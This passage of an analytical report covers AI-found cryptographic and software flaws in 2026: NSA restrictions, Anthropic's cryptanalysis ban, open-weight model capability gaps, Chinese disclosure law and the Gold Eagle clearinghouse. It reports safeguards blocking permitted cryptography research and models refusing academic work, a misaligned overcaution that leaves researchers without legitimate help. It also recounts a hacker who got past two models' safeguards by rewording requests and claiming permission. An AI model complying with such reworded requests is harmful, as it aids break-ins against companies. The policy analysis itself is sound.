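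The word "broken" makes the guesses sound more alarming than they may be. Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack takes less computation than the designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. Suppose a new attack reduced the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100. A computer doing a trillion steps a second would still need about 40 billion years. If the work fell to 2^70 steps, a thousand such computers would need only about two weeks. Both of these hypothetical attacks would fit Schneier's description, but only the second would let a spy agency read messages.

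Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Attacks usually improve once someone has found a way in, and companies would need time to replace their equipment even if the present attack were harmless.

### What the NSA reportedly wants

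Reuters' two sources said the NSA was considering three kinds of rules for AI companies. People in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would also get a first look at any significant AI-assisted codebreaking result. The sources said the agency had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

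The clearance rule would be unusual, since governments normally require clearances for access to official secrets and rarely for theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to see it.

Seeing an attack first would matter most to the NSA's work as a spy agency. Suppose it has recorded years of encrypted traffic between the ambassador's laptop and the foreign ministry. If an AI company gave it an efficient attack on the elliptic curve they used, it could read the recordings. It could also urge every American company to stop using the curve, because telling people to replace a method does not tell them how to break it. A software patch, by contrast, can reveal the flaw it fixes. With a mathematical weakness, the NSA can therefore protect Americans who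 follow its advice and still spy on foreigners who are slow to do so. Nobody has reported that the agency is doing this.

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was protecting AI companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. DiMolfetta noted that the agency left open whether it had asked for a pause. Officials may see a pause in one sensitive field as a security measure that does not slow AI progress as a whole.

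Sam Altman of OpenAI came closest to confirming the reports. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies did it and who saw the results. His remarks fit the reports of a pause but did not confirm one. The request is probably real, since Reuters, The New York Times and the Financial Times all reported it and the NSA avoided a direct answer. The proposed rules are less certain because Reuters' account of them depends on two unnamed people, at least one of whom was plainly unhappy about the pause.

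### Anthropic's ban on codebreaking research

Anthropic changed its rules for customers on the day of the NSA's statement. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* prohibits anyone from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break encryption. The ban also covers attempts to solve the mathematical problems that widely used cryptography depends on, such as recovering a from aG.

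Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have new safeguards that enforce the ban. The safeguards also cover attacks on post-quantum methods and on the design of secure communication protocols, the rules two computers follow to set up a protected connection. They apply to every customer, including those in the Cyber Verification Program, so a company that Anthropic trusts to break into power-grid equipment with the owner's permission cannot use Claude to look for a new attack on that equipment's encryption.

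Claude should still help with ordinary security work, such as adding encryption to an app or replacing an outdated cipher. If a programmer has generated keys from a predictable starting number, which makes them easy to guess, Claude should find and fix the error, because the mistake is in the code and the underlying method is sound.

Anthropic warns that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and mathematics that overlaps with it, such as number theory or the study of how much computation problems require. Repeating the HAWK experiment would be a borderline case. HAWK is not widely used, so an attack on it may not violate the policy, but it is a proposed post-quantum signature, and the safeguards could easily block the request. The same experiment on ML-DSA would clearly violate the policy.

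Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006 percent of Opus sessions. The rate could be much higher for cryptographers, who make up a tiny share of users but may account for most of the refusals.

The ban closely resembles the reported NSA proposal to limit commercial users. Three days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent new attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA may have asked for this, but the companies also had good reason to do it themselves, because they had just learned that their models could find such attacks and a customer with a similar model might repeat the discovery.

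### The case for secrecy

VandeHei reports a fear of Chinese theft, which is one argument for secrecy. A stolen mathematical idea could be unusually damaging because a spy might be able to carry it in a few pages of notes, whereas stealing an AI model means copying enormous files and then needing powerful computers to run it. Even publishing only the name of the weak encryption method could help a rival by showing where to search.

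The other strong argument is that everyone needs time to migrate to new encryption. How much a delay helps depends on what the encryption protects. The mathematician Michele Mosca described the problem for messages with an inequality. Let x be how long a message must stay secret, y how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z how long until an enemy can break it. Some messages will be exposed if x + y is greater than z.

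Suppose the ministry's reports must stay secret for ten years and the ministry needs one year to switch encryption methods. A spy who starts recording its traffic now will be able to read at least some secrets while they still matter, unless the attack takes at least 11 years to become practical. Delaying the attack by six months protects only some of the reports. The NSA also warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

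For signatures, x does not matter. A forged update can harm the firewall only if the firewall still accepts the old signature method, so its maker only needs to finish switching methods before an attacker learns to forge signatures. A six-month delay could prevent the attack completely. Secrecy therefore has a better chance of protecting software updates than messages that spies have already recorded.

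Altman's view that encryption deserves special treatment also has some merit. A flaw in a firewall exposes that product's customers, while a practical attack on a widely used elliptic curve could expose banks, hospitals and governments at once. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on 8 December and proposed that some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, might be restricted to government institutions and national laboratories.

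### Who knew first?

Soghoian thinks the underlying question in the dispute is whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and the public knows very little about what they have achieved since the Second World War. If its mathematicians had found the same attack years ago, the agency would have been using a secret that the AI companies were about to expose. A request to stop work would then have protected an intelligence source as well as the public.

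The strongest clue in favour of this dates from 2015, when the NSA dropped the P-256 curve from its recommendations for national security systems and kept the larger P-384. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined several explanations for the agency's announcement but could not settle on one. The NSA may have known of a weakness, or it may only have wanted a wider safety margin for military secrets. This clue matters only if 256-bit curves are the problem now.

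The December warning does little to show whether Soghoian's suspicion is right. An agency that depended on the weakness would normally not want everyone to change methods. But after two companies had found it independently, the NSA could expect a foreign government to find it too, and would then have good reason to warn Americans even if it had used the weakness for years.

Soghoian also argues that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is biased. Officials have not said whether its board, which has no members from industry or the public, reviewed these weaknesses. Some outside experts may know, but Soghoian understands that they have sworn to keep quiet and could lose access to the information if they spoke. The NSA is therefore the main source of technical advice on a subject where many cryptographers deeply distrust it.

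### What happens to public research?

In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest case against the restrictions. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the controls could give the NSA what it has wanted for half a century, an end to independent cryptography research, "all in the name of AI safety".

He thinks the controls would slow the repair in the short term. Engineers need to understand an attack, find the systems it affects and design replacements, and strong AI models could help with each step. Colleagues have already told him that models were refusing academic work that the models had helped with a few weeks earlier. He expects companies such as Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers get none.

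Over several years, he expects some American cryptographers to move to Europe and others to join AI companies, where their research would be effectively secret. Talented foreign students might stop coming to the United States. His own field would suffer if this happened, so he is not a neutral observer, and one week of refusals is too short to test his predictions. Academics can still do cryptanalysis by hand, as they did until recently. But the HAWK result makes that less reassuring, since a model quickly found what expert reviewers had missed. If such results become common, cryptographers without a strong model will have trouble keeping up.

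The restrictions also conflict with the government's advice. Officials want everyone to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are fairly new. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", yet Anthropic's customers can no longer use its best models to make those attempts. The companies could continue testing privately, if the pauses allow it, but outsiders would have to take their word that ML-KEM and ML-DSA had passed.

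Others object that secrecy will fail anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, because foreign companies will do the research that American ones cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They included this in a statement about withholding their findings, which suggests they had accepted limits they did not entirely agree with. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry leaders and independent experts argue that research controls would harm national security.

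Timing is the weak point in the case for secrecy. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The two companies expect their migration to continue into 2027, and most organisations will probably take longer. A rival that is 90 days behind in general ability might need much longer to find the same weakness, since it would have to choose the right problem and spend heavily on it. But if it did find the weakness in 90 days, most of the world would still be using the old methods.

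### The fight over academic papers around 1980

The reported request for a first look has a close precedent. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms-export law. The government later put secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then withdrew the orders after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued publicly that open research could damage national security. In 1981 a study group formed at the agency's urging recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice, and public cryptography continued to grow.

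Then, as now, the NSA wanted to see results before the public did and relied largely on voluntary cooperation. But AI-assisted research depends on tools that companies control. A mathematician in 1980 needed little more than paper and a library, so the agency had to persuade hundreds of people at many universities. An agency that wants to limit AI-assisted research today can start with three companies, each of which can change within a day what its customers' models will do. This makes control easier as long as those companies stay ahead.

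In 1980 the NSA was also probably far ahead of academic researchers. In 2026 private companies found weaknesses and brought them to the government. The NSA could ask them to keep quiet, but it could not be sure that nobody else would find the same weaknesses.

### Export controls in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, so American companies often sold foreigners weaker versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about four times the number of operations in Claude's attack on HAWK-256. In 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

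Foreign programmers wrote their own strong encryption, and American companies complained about lost sales. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. The government dropped most of the controls around that time. The damage lasted longer because many web servers still supported the weakened keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force some browsers and servers to use them.

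Soghoian's point about mathematics is strongest here. The government failed to stop the spread of knowledge that foreigners could develop themselves, and the attempt left Americans less secure. According to Reuters, a clearance rule would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptography since then.

The aims are nearly opposite, however. In the 1990s, the government wanted to stop foreigners from using strong encryption so that it could read their messages. Now the NSA is urging people to adopt the strongest encryption available and trying to control attacks on older encryption. Someone who thinks the export controls were wrong could consistently support keeping an attack secret until people have switched. The comparison fits better if safeguards also block the design of new encryption, which Anthropic admits its own may do.

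### Dual_EC

Much of today's distrust stems from Dual_EC, a method for generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006 with the NSA's help. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, and a spy who can predict them can work out the key. Dual_EC produced its numbers from two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and a short sample of the generator's output, that person could predict all its later output.

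In 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents indicated that the NSA had deliberately put this weakness into the standard, and NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC. Reuters later reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Intruders had already taken advantage of the scheme in 2012, when they changed the Q point in Juniper Networks' firewall software and could then decrypt traffic that the company's customers believed was private. They did this even though the scheme looked like a perfect NOBUS weakness, since only the holder of the secret number could use it.

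Dual_EC shows that the NSA was willing to harm a public standard to help its spies, so cryptographers have good reason to be wary when the agency recommends methods but keeps its evidence secret. The companies say the weaknesses found in 2026 are properties of the mathematics itself, and Dual_EC is not evidence that the agency created them. The recommended replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also have a better history than Dual_EC. Academic and industry researchers from several countries designed them for a public competition, in which rivals tried for years to break them.

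Outsiders discovered the danger in Dual_EC by studying the published standard and asking how an attacker might defeat it. A researcher who asks Claude for help with the same kind of study today could trigger Anthropic's new safeguards, which cover attacks on current standards.

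## Can one country's restrictions hold when others release similar models?

One country's restrictions would probably hold for only some months. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and nobody can recall, was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. An October estimate put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so neither Anthropic's vetting nor the export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic in June would keep anyone from using it. Other governments also have rules about software flaws, which affect who learns first about a flaw that someone there finds with AI.

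### China's two-day rule

An American company that finds a flaw in its own product can usually fix it without telling any official, but Chinese companies have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days since 1 September 2021, as Mosk explains. Researchers in China may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not share them with any organisation abroad except the product's maker.

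Suppose a Chinese company made the imaginary firewall. The company learns of the faulty login page on Monday, and the ministry knows by Wednesday. If the patch takes a month, officials know a way into every customer's network for nearly four weeks before it is fixed. The NSA has to find or buy such a flaw and then argue for keeping it, whereas the Chinese ministry receives the report even if no spy was looking for the flaw.

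A Chinese researcher may still warn a foreign maker, but warning only the maker can bring penalties. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by privately reporting Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

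### Do Chinese state hackers benefit?

Chinese intelligence has the opportunity to learn of software flaws reported to the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares those reports. One recipient is China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a spy agency. This is good evidence that reports can reach the spy agency, but it does not show that any particular flaw did.

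Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and that the new rules were a likely reason. The timing fits, but China was also investing heavily in hacking, and a count of attacks cannot show where the attackers got their flaws. Microsoft acted on its suspicion in August 2025, when it stopped sending demonstration exploits before releasing patches to security firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China.

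The clearest single case dates from November 2018, before the rules, when a researcher won a Chinese hacking contest with a chain of iPhone exploits. MIT Technology Review later reported that American officials had concluded that China used the same attack to spy on Uyghurs in the two months before Apple patched it. If so, the state could already get flaws from researchers without a reporting law. The case makes it more plausible that spies use reported flaws, but it also makes it less clear how much the 2021 rules changed.

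### When a Chinese model finds the flaw

The rules apply to companies and people, whatever tool they use, so the outcome depends on who is running the model:

- If a Chinese router maker searches its own code with a DeepSeek model and finds 300 flaws, it owes the ministry 300 reports within two days. AI then increases the state's supply of fresh flaws automatically, even if patches take as long as ever.
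- If staff at a Chinese AI company find a flaw in an American browser, they may tell the browser's maker. They could not circulate the details among a group of foreign companies, and after Alibaba's experience they would be wise to tell the ministry too.
- If a programmer in Berlin finds the flaw with a Chinese model she has downloaded, the Chinese rules have no hold on her.

The first two cases are bad for an American agency that holds the same flaw, because a rival service might learn of it before the maker has a patch. No limit on American models would prevent that.

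China may soon restrict exports of the models as well. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of banned or restricted exports (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. It covers models deployed abroad but not remote access through a company's servers (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

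That is nearly the reverse of the June order to Anthropic, which treated remote use as an export. The draft may change, and it is unclear whether posting a model's files online for everyone would count as deploying it abroad. If it does, Beijing could do more than Washington to keep strong Chinese open-weight models from the rest of the world.

### Britain decides inside one agency

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, runs its own equities process and published an outline in November 2018. As in the United States, the default is to report a flaw to the software's maker. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider each flaw first. If they can't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The centre's chief executive heads a further committee for disputes, and exceptional cases can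 reach the Foreign Secretary.

The American board includes civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce. In Britain, other departments join when the subject requires it, so intelligence staff might argue over the imaginary firewall almost entirely among themselves. It helps that a defender chairs the British board, though that defender works for the same agency as the hackers. But Britain has an outside check that the American process lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who inspects the intelligence agencies, oversees how GCHQ applies the process.

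Both countries make an exception for allies. GCHQ need not review a flaw if a partner put it through a similar process before sharing it. A flaw that the NSA finds and passes to GCHQ may therefore be reviewed only in Washington, even if British hospitals use the affected product.

### What America's allies received, and what they asked for

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, evaluated Mythos Preview. According to Mosk, the model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and no model could solve any of them a year earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that nobody was defending, it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

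AISI belongs to Britain's science ministry, so its tests do not show that GCHQ's hackers can use the model on real targets. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly gained access in June as well. Ten days later, Washington's order covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. An ally that builds its defences around an American model can therefore lose it at a few hours' notice. By contrast, users can run open-weight models privately, and no provider can change or retire them, which AISI lists among their benefits.

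The Five Eyes statement came out on 22 June, during that shutdown. In the statement, published by NSA, the leaders of the five countries' cybersecurity agencies wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". According to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, they warned that the most advanced models could bypass current defences within months and urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly.

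Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the agencies' statement as an admission that nobody can now confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That is his inference; the agencies asked for preparation. Most of them are part of signals intelligence services, which would lose some of the secret flaws they hold if everyone followed the advice. The advice is only slight evidence against hoarding, though, because a general appeal rarely persuades a foreign ministry to replace a particular firewall.

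### How far behind are open-weight models?

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day that a closed model on public sale had matched its score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

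The longer figure is for hacking alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months before. Other measurements fall on both sides:

| Who measured | When in 2026 | What | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall ability | 4 months |
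| AISI | Summer | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Summer | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months for the best model |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Overall ability | 3 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag was measured. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi was 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Barry's estimate came before that release, so the gap in hacking may have narrowed since.

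The measured gap also depends on the test. AISI found a smaller gap on short exercises than on long attacks, which also require a model to plan and keep going, but it had fewer long attacks to compare and trusts that result less. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so private tests better indicate how it would perform against a spy's target.

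For a restriction, the lag should also be measured from an earlier date than in Raschka's method. He counts from the day a closed model goes on public sale, but Mythos Preview never went on sale; Anthropic announced it on 7 April. A lag of six to seven months from then would put an open-weight equal in October or November, but AISI cautions that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. June's best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was still far behind. Mosk reports that it scored 21.4 on a US government test of writing exploits, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

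However, an attacker may not need an open model as capable as the restricted one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. A restricted model can find a flaw that no open model would have found, and an open model can then use the published fix to locate it.

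A lag before other countries release similar models would only delay an agency's loss of its secret flaws. Suppose that making a model as good as Mythos available to everyone would raise the agency's yearly losses from 12 percent to 60 percent, the invented figure used earlier. If the model stays scarce for six months, an agency that started with 100 flaws would have 94 left, compared with 63 if everyone had been searching. Six months after an open-weight equal arrives, it would have 59. The delay would give the agency time to finish an operation or look for replacements, but it would not preserve the stockpile. This calculation also leaves out the flaws that Apple, Microsoft and the other Glasswing partners find in the meantime.

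### Moonshot trims its own model

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at writing exploits as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage where the model learns by attempting tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

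Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version, with the cuts, solved 81 percent.

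*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had reached 33.3 percent. So the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro gets far more help than K3 could give, and can try to train the missing material back in.

Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to its aim, the limit on its open models' hacking ability rises whenever an American company releases a stronger model, and should stay lower if American companies hold back. So although American law has no influence in Beijing, American restraint might have some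 through example.

But one company's restraint does not bind others. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When a DeepSeek model occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, they asked again.

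The difficulty comes from within the United States as well as from China. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that matches the overall score Claude Fable 5 had in June. Because its weights are open, Ergo reportedly falls outside the US government's testing framework.

### What can a few months buy?

Uren thinks keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to focus on securing networks instead of banning exports. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed American models. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged one violation of its rules and the other flagged nine. The man reworded his requests, claimed to have permission and carried on. Uren believes the man could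 now do the same with an open model on his own machine.

The example is better evidence about ordinary break-ins than about secret flaws. The hacker was not looking for decades-old flaws in a browser, and Uren concedes that the open model Kimi K2.5 was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But he wrote in June, and the scores of the autumn models have since made his forecast look more plausible.

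Uren could cite AISI's figures to support his view, but AISI treats the lag as time for defenders who have the stronger model to prepare. A lag of months helps if defenders use it, and the Glasswing companies did fix and publish many more flaws without slowing down. If a browser maker patches a flaw in April and its users' machines update automatically in May, an open model that learns to find the flaw in November comes too late to help anyone attack those machines with it.

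The six to seven months before an open model catches up may be too short for volunteers to patch the software they maintain. Between May and November, known patches for the flaws found in Anthropic's search of open-source software averaged a little over three a day. At that pace, maintainers would produce roughly 650 patches before an open model caught up. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws were still waiting in November, and clearing them would take almost four years. AI may help maintainers work faster, and some patches go unrecorded, but maintainers would have to work about seven times as fast to finish in time.

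The months-long head start also helps only those who have the model. Anthropic bars Huawei and Lenovo from Mythos, but people far outside China use their equipment. A hospital in Kenya with a Chinese router gets no head start from Glasswing. Its best hope of an early search for flaws in that router may be an open-weight model, which is Moonshot's argument for releasing one.

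## What reforms have been proposed for flaws that AI finds?

Reformers have proposed new limits on which flaws the US government may keep secret, new places to send reports, and better ways to get flaws repaired. So far the government has set up a voluntary clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which collects reports of flaws and helps coordinate patches. When the government announced Gold Eagle in July 2026, it did not explain what would stop an intelligence agency from using a report before the software's maker had fixed the flaw.

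### A board built for a few flaws

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued that AI would soon find so many flaws that the government needed to change how it keeps flaws for hacking operations. Daniel ran the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in the Obama White House, and Healey led the 2016 Columbia study of it. They said most governments conduct hacking operations to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries, so the two seem to object to the process and not to hacking itself.

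The process dates from a time when there were few enough flaws for a board that meets once a month to discuss them properly. In 2016 Healey estimated, with moderate confidence, that the NSA's whole stockpile came to dozens of flaws. He had expected hundreds, Fortune reported. He also thought the agency was adding fewer than ten a year, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA zero day stockpile may only contain dozens of vulnerabilities*.

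Suppose NSA staff now use a model to find 3,000 flaws a year, and the agencies agree about nine in ten of them. The board would still have 300 disputes to settle, or 25 at each monthly meeting. At twenty minutes per dispute, each meeting would last more than eight hours. If the board let the NSA keep 200 flaws a year and each stayed useful for three years, the board would also have about 600 old decisions to review every year.

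The board could save time by making rules for whole classes of flaws. It might, for example, automatically report every flaw in a web browser and meet only about unusual cases. But such a rule could not account for how badly the government needed a particular ministry's files. The board could also let each permission to keep a flaw expire after a few months unless the agency argued for renewal. Agencies would then probably give up many flaws they did not value enough to defend.

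### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the June executive order required the Treasury to set up. The order gave the Treasury 30 days and required it to consult the national cyber director, the NSA's director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, according to the text in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. When the White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, the clearinghouse was already operating from the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said it would coordinate patching "at a speed and scale never seen before".

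Gold Eagle collects flaws that companies and government agencies find. It uses VINCE, an existing CISA platform for handling vulnerability reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Its tasks under the order include coordinating searches and patches, confirming that flaws are real, and ranking them. Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws by the time of the announcement, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

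Nobody has to report anything to Gold Eagle, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out, and it mainly coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them. Participation may become less voluntary for banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that regulators could later refer to the scheme when setting security expectations for banks.

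It is less clear who sees the reports. The order requires the Treasury only to consult the NSA's director, but Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the director as a member of the clearinghouse. A September overview, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), names the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, as the clearinghouse's managers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the government had not specified who would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. These details matter because a collection of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target for foreign spies.

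Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* also considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) asks whether CISA or the Pentagon should have led instead of the Treasury. It also includes a call for the government to fund repairs and give more help to the maintainers of open-source software.

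Money for repairs may matter more than which department is in charge. Anthropic alone had nearly 4,500 reported flaws without a known patch in November, and someone still has to write the patches after the flaws are ranked. Volunteer maintainers don't have staff to reassign, as Microsoft did when it dealt with an earlier wave of insecure software. Healey recalled in a July essay for Lawfare that the company took 8,500 employees off new Windows features while its security engineers spent two months retraining them.

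### Can an agency use a report before the fix?

Suppose an AI company reports the faulty login page on the imaginary firewall to both the firewall's maker and Gold Eagle. If an NSA hacker could read the report, the NSA could start breaking into customers' firewalls long before the patch was ready. The VEP would offer little protection, because its board decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw, and in this case the maker already knows.

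Nobody has reported that the NSA uses Gold Eagle this way, and the agency has a reason not to, because participation is voluntary and companies that suspected such use would probably stop sending reports. The NSA also publicly supports prompt repair. The day after the launch, it joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies in publishing guidance on coordinated disclosure, according to Inside Privacy. But a binding rule would be a stronger safeguard than guidance and self-interest.

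The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to tell national authorities within 24 hours about flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. While the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that governments might misuse these reports and asking the EU to forbid agencies from using them for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The American government could apply the proposed ban to Gold Eagle.

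Enforcing it would be difficult. An analyst who heard only that someone had found a serious flaw in the firewall's login page could point a model at that page and find the flaw again within hours. The agency could then truthfully say that its own search had found it. A log of who opened each report, checked by an outside inspector, would make this riskier, but keeping the reports away from the agency's hackers altogether would work better.

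### Putting the process into law

In May 2017, days after WannaCry, Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act to establish a review board in law. The secretary of homeland security would have chaired it, and the NSA, CIA, FBI, Commerce Department and Office of the Director of National Intelligence would have had permanent seats. The bill died without a vote. In January 2018, the House passed a much narrower bill that would have required Homeland Security to report on how it coordinates disclosure, but it did not become law either.

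In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson revives the idea of putting the process into law. Experts in vulnerability reporting would design a legal framework that accounts for Americans' growing ability to find flaws. The law would make the weighing of interests more transparent and set coordinated disclosure as the default. An administration that favors hacking could then not quietly reverse that default, as it can under the present policy.

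A statute might still change less than its supporters hope. The public would not know which flaws the board had kept, so nobody outside government could easily challenge a wrong decision in court. Enforcement would depend on congressional committees having the time and technical staff to examine individual cases. Congress is also slow, and a law with fixed deadlines and a fixed list of board seats could become outdated soon after it passed. A statute would probably work better if it set the default and the reporting duties but left the procedure to regulations.

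### Automatic disclosure, and the agencies' case against it

A stricter reform would remove the board's vote on any flaw that a government employee finds with a commercially available model. The agency would have to report the flaw to the software's maker within a set number of days. The main argument for this is that others can use the same model to find the same flaw, which weakens any "nobody but us" judgement. It would also solve the problem of the board having too many flaws to review, since it would no longer review these.

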